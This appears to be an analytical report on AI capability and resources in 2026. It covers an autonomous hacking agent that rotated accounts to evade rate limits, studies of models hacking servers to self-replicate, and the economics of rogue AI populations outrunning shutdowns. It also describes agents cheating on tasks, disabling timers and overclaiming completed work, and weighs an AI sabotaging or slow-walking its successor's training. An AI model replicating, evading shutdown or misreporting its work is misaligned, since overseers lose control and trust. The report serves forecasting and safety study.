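The human operator supplied the goal, and the agent planned most of the work. Help Net Security's *AI agent that failed to breach Perplexity compromised two other companies* (2026) reports that in one campaign a single agent created 276 follow-up tasks over 19.5 hours and worked on up to 14 at once. It gave up on 37 lines of attack but later used 19 of them as starting points for new attempts. On 2 November the agent sent Perplexity about 48,000 requests in 13 minutes. Whenever the company's limits slowed it down, it switched to a new account,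 using more than 40 in total, according to The Hacker News' *Autonomous AI Hacker Targets Perplexity, Reportedly Breaches Two Other Companies* (2026).

None of this worked against Perplexity, whose own agent had noticed the traffic and alerted the security staff. But the attacker had left thousands of files exposed on a server, and Perplexity learned from them that the attacker's agent had broken into two other companies. At one, it had taken administrator control of a customer's workspace and obtained cloud credentials, but these didn't include permission to use Bedrock. At the other, it had run a program for 15 hours that collected passwords and keys, but Bedrock rejected its requests. NDTV Profit's *'13 Minutes, 48,000 Requests'* (2026) reports that Perplexity warned both companies on 4 November, while the intrusions were still going on.

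The agent therefore gained a position at two of three companies and model access at none. As in the Hugging Face incident, it obtained rights that didn't help it reach its goal. Three attempts are too few to estimate the odds well, because a method that fails three times in a row could still have a true success rate as high as 63% (the upper limit at 95% confidence). The attacker's server was also probably one part of a larger operation, and Perplexity cautions that agents can overstate their success in their notes.

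If the agent had succeeded, its operator would have gained the new access. Perplexity does not know what the operator wanted it for. The operator could have used it to run a better attack agent, which would have completed the loop, or to run a chat service like the one in 2024.

### Earning, renting and copying

An agent that earned its own money could rent servers and start copies of itself, which could then earn money to pay for more copies, all without having to steal a model. METR called this rogue replication in a threat model it published in November 2024. The loop is longer than the one based on theft, but it could in principle run without a human operator, and the copies themselves would keep the gains.

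Ånestrand (2025), in *AI 2027*, turns this idea into a scenario that branches off from a well-known forecast of the same name. In the scenario, people release a capable open-weight model in mid-2026, and some of them let it run on its own, with money and instructions to copy itself. About 100,000 self-copying AIs are running by November 2026 and about a million in early 2027. Around 70% exist to earn money, and most of these send some of it to the people who launched them, so people still hold a good part of the gain.

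November 2026 has passed, and the attackers that Symantec, Google and Perplexity described that year were people using agents. This doesn't fit the scenario's dates well, although a well-hidden population of agents would leave few traces.

UK AISI's *RepliBench*, a set of tests from April 2025, divides replication into four stages. The agent has to obtain its own weights, get money or computing power, install itself on new machines, and avoid being removed from them. AISI tested seven models on 20 groups of tasks across these stages and mostly simulated outside services such as cloud companies.

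The best model had a better than even chance of success in 15 of the 20 groups, and in 9 of 20 when only the hardest versions counted. But AISI counted a task as solved if any of ten attempts worked. If attempts are independent, an even chance over ten attempts requires only a small chance p on each:

p = 1 − 0.5^(1/10) ≈ 7%

An agent can realistically make ten attempts at filling in a web form, but it is less likely to get ten attempts at copying weights out of a guarded company, where the first failure may set off an alarm.

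The models were good at renting servers through a provider's website and at handling cryptocurrency. They had some success in persuading simulated people to give them money. They failed completely at identity checks, in which a bank or cloud company asks customers to prove who they are. AISI expected better image generation to change that soon. A human helper could also pass the check on the agent's behalf, but the helper would then own the account and could empty it.

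Models also struggled to get past realistic protections on the weights and to set up copies that would keep running reliably. They sometimes reported work they had not done or left out a step that seemed unethical, so some failures did not reflect a lack of skill.

AISI designed the tests to help rule out replication. A model that fails a necessary step probably can't replicate, but one that passes every step separately may still fail when it has to do them in sequence.

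### Copying in later tests

*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (May 2026) tested several of these steps together. Each model had to break into a vulnerable server, install a complete working copy of itself there and have the copy do the same to another server. The success rate was 6% for Anthropic's Opus 4 and 81% for Opus 4.6, and 0% for OpenAI's GPT-5 and 33% for GPT-5.4. All four models came out within about a year.

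From a single prompt and without human help, the open-weight model Qwen3.6-27B spread across four machines on three continents, breaking into each through a different flaw. This is the study's most realistic result because anyone can download Qwen's weights, so the agent doesn't have to steal them. Models such as Opus 4.6 run on their developers' servers, so outside a test they would first have to obtain their own weights, one of the steps models did worst on in RepliBench.

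Breaking into a server also avoids the identity check, since the agent never becomes a customer. The May test therefore got around two of the three weak steps that AISI had found. It did not settle whether an agent could manage the third, staying on the machine. The researchers had chosen servers with known weaknesses, and a real owner may notice that a large model is using the processors. The copies also didn't have to earn anything.

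*Self-Replicating Language Models* (2026) studied replication on a much smaller scale, testing whether models could write a short program, a tiny language model that could reproduce its own code. Five of nine leading models wrote one whose offspring also reproduced, while models small enough to run on a local computer could not. Writing such a program is a different skill from moving a large model's own weights to a new server, so the result adds little to the estimate of how likely a Qwen-like model is to spread. It does show that the ability to write a self-copying program is common among leading models and not limited to one company's.

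### When a population grows

A population of copies grows only if new copies appear faster than old ones disappear. An example with invented numbers shows how sensitive the outcome is. Suppose each copy runs on a server with eight graphics processors at $2 an hour each, which costs $384 a day. Starting another copy requires a nonrefundable deposit of 30 days' rent, or $11,520. The copies pool their profits, and the authorities or cloud companies shut down 2% of them every day.

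If r is the daily revenue per copy, c the daily rent, K the cost of starting a copy and d the share of copies lost per day, the population's daily growth rate g is:

g = (r − c) / K − d

| | Revenue of $500 a day | Revenue of $800 a day |
|---|---|---|
| Profit per copy per day | $116 | $416 |
| Time for one copy to fund another | 99 days | 28 days |
| New copies per day | 1.0% | 3.6% |
| Copies shut down per day | 2.0% | 2.0% |
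| Net change per day | −1.0% | +1.6% |
| Result | halves in about 70 days | doubles in about 43 days |

Revenue differs by only 60% between the two cases, but the lower-earning population dies out while the other doubles more than eight times in a year. Both make a profit every day, but the lower-earning group's profit is too small to replace the copies it loses. To keep the population steady, each copy has to earn about $614 a day, which covers its rent and its share of the replacements.

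Pooling savings in a common fund also helps the population grow. If each copy saved alone and lost its savings when somebody shut it down, only 13% of the copies earning $500 would survive the 99 days they need to pay for a successor. Of the copies earning $800, 57% would survive the 28 days they need, and the population would take about 144 days to double instead of 43. Agents that cooperate well would therefore spread faster than equally skilled agents that don't.

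The best agent in the AutoVend simulation increased its company's assets by the equivalent of a little over $200 a day, which is less than the $614 a day needed to rent the server in the example. But one server can answer many requests at the same time, so a copy might run three such businesses at once and just pass the break-even point. It would also need starting capital and 60 vending machines, and it would have to use an open-weight model, since it can't take GPT-6.1 Sol along. A smaller model would cost less to run but might earn less.

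An agent could earn more from crime than from vending machines, and it could avoid rent and deposits altogether by running on stolen servers. Its growth would then depend only on how quickly it found new servers and how long it kept them. If access lasted three weeks on average, which is how long the thief used METR's key, the agent would lose about 5% of its servers a day. To grow, it would need each server to lead to more than one new server within those three weeks. If access lasted two and a half days, as it did at Hugging Face, the agent would lose about 40% of its servers a day.

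The example assumes that revenue per copy stays the same as the number of copies grows, which can't last long. At $384 a day each, the 100,000 AIs in Ånestrand's scenario would pay about $14 billion a year in rent. They would have to get that much from customers or victims, and the first few thousand copies would probably have taken the easiest ones. As copies start to compete, revenue per copy falls and growth stops, even if the shutdown rate doesn't rise.

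Real shutdowns would also be uneven, rather than a steady 2% of copies a day. Copies of one agent tend to use the same software, payment methods and habits, so a cloud company that learns to recognise one may be able to recognise most of the others. A single sweep that removed half of the copies would undo 43 days of growth for the richer population. Steadily shutting down 3.6% of the copies a day, instead of 2%, would stop that population from growing.

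Defenders can also change the other terms of the formula. Stricter identity checks raise the cost of starting a copy, and faster detection of stolen keys shortens the time an agent can run without paying for computing power. These measures would also help against human thieves, so companies have a reason to adopt them before any self-sustaining population of agents exists.

### What more copies add

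A thousand copies can do about a thousand times as much work as one if the work divides into separate jobs. They can write to a thousand companies or search a thousand systems at once, so their combined position could grow very quickly. But every copy has the same weights, so a job that one copy can't do may be beyond all of them.

Running more copies helps most when a single attempt is unlikely to succeed and a correct result is easy to recognise. One copy's discovery can also spread to the rest, as it did during the Hugging Face attack. The gain is much smaller when every copy makes the same mistake, or when nobody can tell which answer is right.

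The population would need better weights to become more skilled in a lasting way. In Ånestrand's scenario, self-copying AIs can improve themselves only by fine-tuning (a short round of extra training) and by improving the software around the model. They lack the computing power for anything more ambitious and stay well behind the models at leading companies. A population might spend its profits on training instead of on new copies, but it would grow more slowly, and shutdowns would offset more of that growth.

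The population in the scenario becomes much more capable in early 2027, when a stronger model leaks from a company and replaces most of the existing AIs within about a month. The new model's skill comes from the companies' research, and from its first day it could use the servers and accounts that the old AIs had gathered. A real population that did no research of its own could gain in the same way each time somebody released a better open-weight model.

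## What computing power, data and tools add inside AI companies

The attacker who targeted Perplexity broke into two companies without reaching the models it wanted. Agents that work inside AI companies have access to such models from the start. The companies use their own models to write code, run experiments and prepare the next model, and agents need processors, internal documents and passwords to do this work. These agents therefore start in a strong position, but how much capability it gives them is an open question.

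### What the agents can reach

In February and March 2026, METR studied the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Its *Progress Report* (2026) summarises the findings. The 80,000 Hours podcast episode *Landmark new METR report* (2026) adds details from a METR researcher who spent three weeks inside Anthropic acting as a hostile model.

An agent can usually use the normal tools of the employee who starts it, including those that launch jobs on the company's cloud computers. Many people in technology companies also let their agents act without asking for approval. Unless AI companies are much stricter than others, some of their agents can do whatever their research scientists can. The METR researcher found that such an agent could set up a small operation of its own, with enough computing power to run about one copy of a leading model.

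The model weights are harder to reach. At Anthropic and OpenAI, two users have to approve access to them, so an agent with one employee's permissions would need to persuade a second approver. In May 2026, Google DeepMind was planning a similar rule, and 80,000 Hours knew of none at Meta, xAI or DeepSeek. The rule would be less protective if a company let another agent give the second approval, since agents in the influence experiments approved far more requests when the other side lied to them.

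METR concluded that agents at these companies could plausibly start a "rogue deployment", a set of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It also concluded that they could not hide a large one from an active investigation, or keep it going once the company made shutting it down a priority. An agent inside a company can gain extra computing power quickly but would probably lose it soon. METR expected this to change within months as models improved.

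An agent may want extra computing power simply because its task usually comes with a spending limit. In one METR test, Claude Opus 4.6 was supposed to solve a problem with the help of the older model GPT-3.5, but the account it had been given was out of credit. The agent reasoned that the scoring program checked only the answers, so it searched the internet for a free model and used that instead. Within one task, it turned capability into position by gaining access to another model, then turned that position back into capability by using the model. Outside artificial scenarios, METR knew of no agent that had taken extreme steps to gain long-term power.

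In September 2026 Anthropic published figures on its own use of Claude. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at any one time on the company's most-used internal platform. Anthropic analysed more than a billion agent decisions in August. If nearly all of them came from that platform, each agent averaged one decision about every 80 seconds, around the clock.

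Anthropic controls the resources these agents use, including the computing power it rents from cloud companies, and can withdraw them at any time. It also decides what the computing power is used for. In a sample week in July, about 6% of the computing power for AI research went to safety work.

### Tools

GPT-6 Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 are an unusually clean measurement of what tools can add. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of interactive puzzles whose rules the player has to discover by trial and error. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026), the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, reported two scores for the model on the same day: 62.7% with the foundation's standard software and 99.9% with software that used OpenAI's own context management features.

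A language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, and a long game produces more than that. Context management means choosing which earlier moves and observations to keep, shorten or delete. If a useful detail is deleted, the player may waste moves testing a switch again or walking back to a locked door.

The foundation uses the 62.7% score to compare Astra with other companies' models, because the standard software works the same way for every provider. In this report's terms, that score is closer to Astra's capability, and the 99.9% is its effective capability with a better tool. The higher score is the better guide to what Astra will do inside OpenAI, since agents there can presumably use OpenAI's software.

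The software removed almost all of the remaining errors, so the benchmark can't show whether an even better tool would add more. The comparison also doesn't separate the effect of the software from the effect of any additional computing it made useful. A model can make good use of more moves in a long game only if it keeps track of the game.

This gain lasts only as long as the access, because Astra's weights never changed. If somebody switches it back to the standard software, its score should return to about 63%. The gain is also hard to keep exclusive. ARC Prize, an outside organisation, could use OpenAI's features, so an agent doesn't have to work at OpenAI to benefit from them.

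### Computing power while an agent works

Like extra copies of an AI system, more inference compute mostly allows more attempts, so it helps most where a good result is easy to recognise. METR found that agents did best on tasks where progress is easy to verify, such as rewriting an existing program, finding security flaws or making code faster. On such projects, they completed work that takes human experts days or weeks. They did much worse when a task required strategic judgement, stealth or accurate predictions of an opponent's actions.

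The 32-step attack that UK AISI uses in its tests can illustrate how much a retry is worth. Suppose that each step succeeds 90% of the time, that the agent always notices a failure and that it can try a failed step again without harm. If it gets r tries at each step, then:

chance of completing the attack = (1 − 0.1ʳ)³²

| Tries allowed at each step | Chance of completing all 32 steps |
|---|---|
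| 1 | 3% |
| 2 | 72% |
| 3 | 97% |
| 4 | 99.7% |

Allowing a second try at each step helps enormously and adds few attempts, because the agent needs it at only about three of the 32 steps. Tries beyond the third add almost nothing. A larger budget also doesn't help if the model can't do one of the steps at all, and the agent may never get a second try if a failed attempt sets off an alarm.

Returns can also flatten because agents learn to pass the test without doing the work. According to 80,000 Hours, Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80% of its attempts at one programming task that METR had made very hard. Another model, told to speed up a program, disabled the timer. Companies report much lower rates of cheating on ordinary tasks, since agents cheat most when a task is very difficult or impossible.

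Suppose that each attempt has a 2% chance of producing a real solution and an 8% chance of producing a fake one that the automatic checker accepts, and that the agent stops at the first result that passes. These numbers are invented, but they show what a bigger budget does in that situation:

| Attempts | Passes the checker | Really solved |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 2% |
| 5 | 41% | 8% |
| 20 | 88% | 18% |
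| 50 | 99% | 20% |

The real success rate cannot exceed 20% however many attempts the agent makes, because four out of five accepted results are fake. A company that looked only at the middle column would think it was getting excellent value from its processors. To raise the limit, it would need a better checker, which in research often means an experienced person with time to read the result.

Some tasks give so little feedback that neither money nor time helps. METR told Claude Opus 4.7 to make as much money as possible with $5,000 and four days of internet access, and it made nothing in four runs. An agent that starts a business may wait days to learn whether anybody wants the product, while one that rewrites code can run the program after every change.

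### Data

An agent inside an AI company can read code and records that outsiders never see. As with the bank's records, the benefit lasts after the access ends only if someone trains a model on that material.

The agents also produce data. Their billion decisions a month form a detailed record of how research and engineering get done, and a company could train its next model on the decisions that turned out well. But identifying those decisions is hard. A test can show within seconds whether a piece of code works, while a choice of research direction may take months to prove right or wrong, and by then many other choices will have affected the outcome. Records of agents' work therefore seem most likely to improve the skills agents are already good at.

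80,000 Hours points out that rewarding a model during training for work it only appeared to do strengthens that habit. OpenAI tested how often its models claimed to have finished an impossible programming task. GPT-5.5 did so in 29% of samples, compared with 7% for the model before it and 10% for the one before that. The results show that a newer model can be much less honest than its predecessor, but they don't show what caused the increase.

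The public knows little about how much data contributes to new models. When METR returned to Anthropic for a second investigation later in the year, it saw no sign that a shortage of data, computing power or ideas would stop progress over the next 12 months. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) notes that METR changed its mind about these obstacles several times during the work and has no confidence in the conclusion. The blogger thezvi complains in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic also removed the analysis of the obstacles from the published version.

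### How much of the research Claude does

Agents can also improve a later model without leaving any record for it to learn from. If an agent finds a more efficient way to train, or fixes a fault that was ruining an experiment, the next model comes out better. The improvement stays in the new model's weights even if the company deletes the agent.

According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), people at the company wrote code and documents themselves until 2023. They then began to copy short pieces of code from chatbots, and from 2025 agents wrote and edited whole files.

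The September figures come from Anthropic's R&D Automation Index, which uses Epoch AI's scale from AL0, where AI has no part in the work, to AL5, where it works without any human. At AL3, the AI does large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4, which Anthropic calls "leads", it completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. The share of Anthropic's AI research and development at AL4 rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. More than 90% was at AL3 or above, and no area that Anthropic measured had reached AL5.

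Anthropic worked out these shares by using its own models to rate Slack messages and other internal records. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company itself considers using AI to evaluate AI-produced work a risk. A model might rate such work too generously. The line between close direction and supervision is also unclear, and in August about two thirds of the work was just below it. A small change in how employees describe their work, or in how the model reads those descriptions, could move a lot of it across the line. The rise is probably too large for the ratings alone to explain, but the exact figure of 26% deserves little weight.

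The index measures who does the work, which is different from how fast the models improve. If the work that Claude led took people no time at all and everything else took as long as before, research would go only 1.35 times as fast:

1 / (1 − 0.26) ≈ 1.35

Even that estimate is too high, because people still have to supervise, and a quarter of the work may not take a quarter of the time. Any larger speed-up would have to come from tasks that people and Claude do together.

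### How much faster the models improve

In August 2026 Anthropic said publicly that AI had sped up its research a good deal but had not yet doubled its pace. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version of the same report, which METR had read. The private version estimated a speedup of just under two times. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but said the true figure might plausibly exceed two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators.

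METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the company's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe. It also considers it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

METR published its own estimate on the same day in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which draws on eleven weeks at the company, about fifteen interviews and data on unreleased Anthropic models. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not be surprised if the figure were 1.3 or 3 times. On Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 (95%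 interval 1.5 to 2.8).

This supersedes the public statement from August, but it is less certain than the interval suggests. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), other reasonable analyses of the data gave values from 1.1 to 2.9, and including all developers' models gave 1.4. Anthropic's older scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. The benchmarks also favour tasks that are easy to check, which agents do best, so progress on other work may be slower.

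Outsiders can't settle this, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the cuts in a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check, but said that publishing the causes of the speed-up could show other developers how to do the same.

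METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. Anthropic's training compute kept growing, but no faster than before. METR guesses, with a lot of uncertainty, that the use of AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. If so, AI contributes about 0.7 of the extra 0.9 in the 1.9 figure, and AI alone would make research about 1.7 times as fast. With the 1.4 figure, AI alone would make research about 1.3 times as fast.

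A full year at 1.7 times the old pace would add progress that used to take more than eight months. The gain for the past year was probably smaller, because AI's contribution grew during the year and METR thinks other factors also influenced the first acceleration in late 2025. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that three of the unreleased models finished training between July and October 2026. Agents' work can therefore go into a new model within months.

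### From faster staff to faster progress

Anthropic's employees report a far larger effect on their own work. In informal Slack polls in October, users of the strongest internal model estimated they were around 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, double what they had reported with Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR treats the polls as very weak evidence. People answered them with little thought, and one person's speed-up doesn't carry over to the whole company because, for example, someone who writes code faster still has to wait for experiments to run.

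Researchers disagree about how much overall progress speeds up when staff work faster. When employees were reporting a fourfold productivity gain, Anthropic estimated that the gain would have to be roughly ten times larger to double overall progress. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, disputes this in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*. It guesses that progress would double if everyone worked about five times as fast, and it reads the AI Futures Project's forecasting model as implying about eight times.

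Each of these views implies an elasticity of progress with respect to staff speed. If the elasticity is constant and making staff x times faster doubles progress, it equals ln 2 / ln x. The last column shows how a real twelvefold speed-up would then affect progress.

| | Speed-up that doubles progress | Elasticity | Pace if staff were 12 times as fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redwood Research | 5 | 0.43 | 2.9 |
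| AI Futures Project | 8 | 0.33 | 2.3 |
| Anthropic | about 40 | 0.19 | 1.6 |

The 1.7 derived from METR's estimates is closest to the last row, so Anthropic may have been right that faster staff add little, but only if the polls are accurate. Using Redwood's elasticity, staff would need to be only about 3.4 times as fast to produce a pace of 1.7, which is plausible if people overrate their own productivity. The measured pace could therefore come from a modest staff speed-up with a large effect on progress, or from a much larger speed-up with little effect. The forecasts differ because the next doubling of staff speed would raise the pace by about 35% with Redwood's elasticity and by about 14% with Anthropic's.

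### Research that outsiders judged

Anthropic's staff told METR in interviews that the speed-up so far comes mainly from people using AI as an assistant, although METR saw some signs that fully autonomous work will soon play a larger part. McCandlish summarized the assessment as showing that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own.

Kirgis and colleagues tested independent work more directly in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026). They gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions behind two unpublished papers for NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. The agents did all the engineering. The people who wrote the original papers judged the results and rejected both. The team repeated one case with GPT-5.6 Sol and got a similar outcome.

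Two rejections are too few to rule out chance. Agents that produced acceptable work 78% of the time would still fail twice in a row in about one case in 20. The original authors might also have been hard to please because they had spent months on the same questions. Still, the result matches METR's finding elsewhere that agents are strong at engineering and weaker at judgement. It is also compatible with Anthropic's index, because an agent can lead a task that a researcher has chosen and will check, yet be unable to decide which question is worth asking or whether an answer is convincing.

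Newer models may do better. Anthropic's unreleased models from the autumn are stronger than Opus 4.8, but nobody has published their results on the same test. A good result would mean more than another rise in the index, because the people judging it would know the subject and have no stake in the company.

### Whether the gain reaches the agent

When an AI agent helps build a better model, the developer gains a product to sell and a better assistant for its researchers. Whether the agent itself gains anything depends on its goals and on whether the new model will share them.

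Most of what METR saw suggests that the agents had narrow aims. They cheated and took extra resources to finish their current task, or to look as if they had. A stronger successor that arrives three months later doesn't help with that, so such an agent would treat building it as just another task.

A system with aims that reach beyond its task would have a reason to care about its successor, but helping to build it could be a mistake. A more capable model with different aims would compete with the earlier one for the same computing power, and would probably win. If q is the chance that the successor shares the earlier system's aims, B the benefit if it does and H the harm if it doesn't, helping pays only when:

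q × B > (1 − q) × H

If the stakes are equal, q has to be above one half. A system that doubted q was that high might do better by working slowly or trying to influence what its successor learns. The developer also can't be sure that a new model will pursue the company's goals.

Two models from one company have a lot in common because the company trains them in similar ways. But OpenAI's results on the impossible programming task, which went from 10% to 7% to 29%, show how much a single habit can change from one model to the next. Similar habits also don't amount to a shared aim. Two models that are each trying to pass their own test have no reason to help each other. However, OpenAI's agents did help one another in July, even though this set back their own tasks. A different model later took over the access they had left behind and used what it found, but nothing suggests that it was continuing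 their work.

An agent could try to make its successor more like itself by changing the training data or the code that scores the new model's answers. If it succeeded, its temporary access would have a lasting effect on the new model's weights. This would require stealth and long-range planning, which METR found agents were bad at in early 2026. Agents will have more chances to try as they do more of the training work. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* accepts that securing and shaping AI systems matters much more once they can build their successors.

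For now, the developer keeps nearly all of the gain. It chooses the next model's aims, controls the owned or rented processors the model runs on, and collects what customers pay.

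## AI companies that turn revenue into computing power and better models

An AI developer can spend its revenue on more computing power, use it to build a better model, and then earn more from that model. OpenAI and Anthropic have both been through this loop several times since 2024, and it involves far more money than any other known loop from capability to position and back. But revenue has covered only part of the spending, and investors have funded the rest in the hope of future revenue. Some of the computing power Anthropic has ordered will not arrive until 2027 or 2028.

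### What a better model earns

AI companies often report annualised revenue, which is their current pace of sales scaled up to a full year. Anthropic's was about $87 million in January 2024, $1 billion at the end of that year and $9 billion at the end of 2025, according to InterCapital's *Meet the Father of Claude*. In May 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced that its annualised revenue had passed $47 billion.

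Anthropic's products and customers also changed over those 28 months, so it's unclear how much of this growth came from better models. OpenAI's results in the autumn of 2026 are more informative, because sales changed within weeks of two launches. Freedom Bunker's *From Bad To Worse* (2026), which relays a Wall Street Journal report, compares what businesses spent on OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. OpenAI's share rose from about 20% in January to nearly 60% in the weeks after it launched GPT-6 in September. Users liked the next model, GPT-6.2, much less, and by early December the share had fallen to the mid-30s.

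These shares come from OpenRouter, a single service that sells access to many companies' models, so they may exaggerate how quickly large customers switch. But EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026) reports that OpenAI's total sales had not grown in two months and that sales for the quarter were running nearly 20% below the company's own projections.

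Anthropic's revenue grew by 144% in the second quarter of 2026 and by about 47% in the third, according to the Russian report *OpenAI заработала рекордные $10 млрд за квартал* (2026). In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger thezvi attributes much of the slowdown to the quality of Anthropic's models compared with OpenAI's at the time.

An AI company's revenue depends on both how good its model is and how far ahead of its rivals it is. A rival's launch can take away customers within weeks, even though the company's own model works as well as before.

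### Revenue and computing costs

Anthropic published its accounts in October 2026 because US law requires this before a company sells shares to the public. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books on what it costs to build* and Mint's *The biggest takeaways from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus* summarise the figures.

OpenAI has postponed its own share sale to 2027 and discloses much less. According to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, the journalist Ed Zitron made OpenAI's audited accounts for 2025 public, and the Financial Times verified them. The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter* relies on one unnamed person for its figures for the third quarter of 2026. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026) repeats the operating loss from that report.

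| Company and period | Revenue ($ billion) | Costs ($ billion) | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, first half of 2025 | 1.16 | 2.33 for computing | Company filing |
| Anthropic, all of 2025 | 4.6 | 7.3 for computing | Company filing |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | 16.3 | 8.95 for computing, 17.0 in total | Company filing |
| Anthropic, third quarter of 2026 | 17.0 | 17.5 in total | Company disclosure |
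| OpenAI, all of 2025 | 13.1 | 34.0 in total | Accounts obtained by a journalist |
| OpenAI, third quarter of 2026 | 10.0 | 20.9 in total | Unnamed source |

(The totals for 2026 are revenue plus the operating loss.)

The two companies' revenues are not quite comparable. When a cloud company such as Amazon sells access to Claude, Anthropic counts the whole sale as revenue, while OpenAI counts only its share of some such sales. In September 2026, reports put OpenAI's annualised revenue at $70 billion, but that figure included partners' gross revenue. Sarah Friar, the company's finance chief, later said that OpenAI's annualised revenue had been close to $50 billion.

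Close to half of OpenAI's costs in 2025, about $17 billion, went to Microsoft, its largest supplier of computing power. This roughly indicates how much OpenAI spent on computing, though some of the money may have paid for other things. The Wall Street Journal now puts OpenAI's computing costs through the end of the decade at around $750 billion.

### Customers' money and investors' money

In 2025 Anthropic's computing bill was 1.6 times its revenue, so investors paid for part of it. In the first half of 2026 the bill was 55% of revenue, and in the second quarter the company made its first operating profit, close to $1 billion.

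By the end of June 2026, Anthropic had raised a total of $141.1 billion and still had $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments. It had therefore used only about $9.4 billion of investors' money in six years. This is partly because Anthropic had announced a $65 billion funding round just a month earlier and had barely had time to spend it. Still, customers now pay for the computing power Anthropic uses.

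Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, counts $441 billion of commitments for computing power. The Wall Street Journal, which thezvi quotes, gives a similar total spread over seven to ten years and notes that Anthropic can't cancel most of it. That comes to between $44 billion and $63 billion a year. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was equivalent to $68 billion a year, so current sales could just about cover these contracts if the company spent little on anything else. Thezvi's own count is roughly $800 billion, or $80 billion a year over ten years, which is more than Anthropic's current revenue.

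OpenAI depends much more on investors. It expects about $35 billion in revenue in 2026, according to Freedom Bunker. CNA's *OpenAI expects cash burn to surge to $45 billion in 2026* (2026) cites unnamed people who say the company will also use up $45 billion of its cash that year. If nearly all the revenue arrives as cash, OpenAI is spending about $80 billion, and its customers cover 44% of that.

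OpenAI has forecast revenue of $105 billion and a cash burn of $40 billion for 2027, which would raise the share of its spending covered by customers to 72%. But revenue would have to triple to meet that forecast. If it only doubled and spending went ahead as planned, investors would have to supply $75 billion instead of $40 billion.

Investors can also speed up the loop. An impressive model raises their valuation of the company, which can then sell shares before the model has earned much. Hindustan Times reports that Anthropic's share sale could raise up to $100 billion, about what the company would earn in a year and a half at its third-quarter pace.

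Investors' expectations can fall quickly too. *Anthropic IPO filing to put AI investment boom to the test* reports that after Anthropic disclosed some financial details, some investors valued it at about $1.5 trillion, down from roughly $2 trillion a week before. In its latest funding round, OpenAI had to accept a valuation of $1.25 trillion instead of $1.4 trillion. Sostav's *Выручка OpenAI в третьем квартале составила $10 млрд* reports that the round initially raised $11 billion of a possible $20 billion. In early December, OpenAI was still struggling to complete it.

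Some investors in AI companies are also their suppliers. Amazon committed another $25 billion to Anthropic in April 2026, according to InterCapital, and Anthropic has agreed to buy $110 billion of cloud services from Amazon by 2036. Part of Amazon's investment will therefore return to it as cloud fees. A supplier may invest when an outsider would not, because it also profits from the company's spending, so its investment is weaker evidence that the models will earn back their cost.

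### From money to a trained model

Raising the money takes weeks or months. Anthropic made its prospectus public in late October and filed *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) on 17 November, after months of preparation.

Chips, power and buildings take longer. InterCapital's list of Anthropic's contracts from mid-2026 includes about 3.5 gigawatts of Google's AI chips, which start to arrive in 2027. Anthropic has leased another 401 megawatts, due in 2027 and 2028 according to Cape Fear Advisors. A planned data centre may also never open. In the United States, local opposition stopped at least 20 data centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

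Renting processors that are already running avoids the wait for construction. Cape Fear Advisors report that Anthropic's contract with SpaceX costs $1.25 billion a month, nearly as much as Anthropic spent on all its computing in an average month of early 2026. But renting doesn't add to the world's supply of processors, and someone else may lose the use of them. Epoch AI estimates that the world's AI computing capacity grows about 3.3-fold a year, so a company that wants its own capacity to grow faster has to take a larger share of the total.

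An AI company has to divide its processors between serving customers and doing research. Epoch AI estimated that in 2024 only about 10% of OpenAI's research computing went to final training runs, and the rest went to experiments. A new model also needs months of training and testing before the company can sell it.

A customer's payment in 2026 can therefore help improve a model within months if it funds processors already running. If it funds a new data centre, the resulting model may not appear until 2028 or later. These delays fit METR's finding that Anthropic's training compute has grown no faster than before, even though its revenue grew 14-fold in a year. Anthropic may also have used most of its new processors to serve customers rather than train models.

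### A model of the whole loop

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, by Tom Cunningham of METR and eight co-authors, breaks the loop into links and describes the strength of each by its elasticity. It examines when AI progress would keep accelerating even if the number of human researchers stayed the same.

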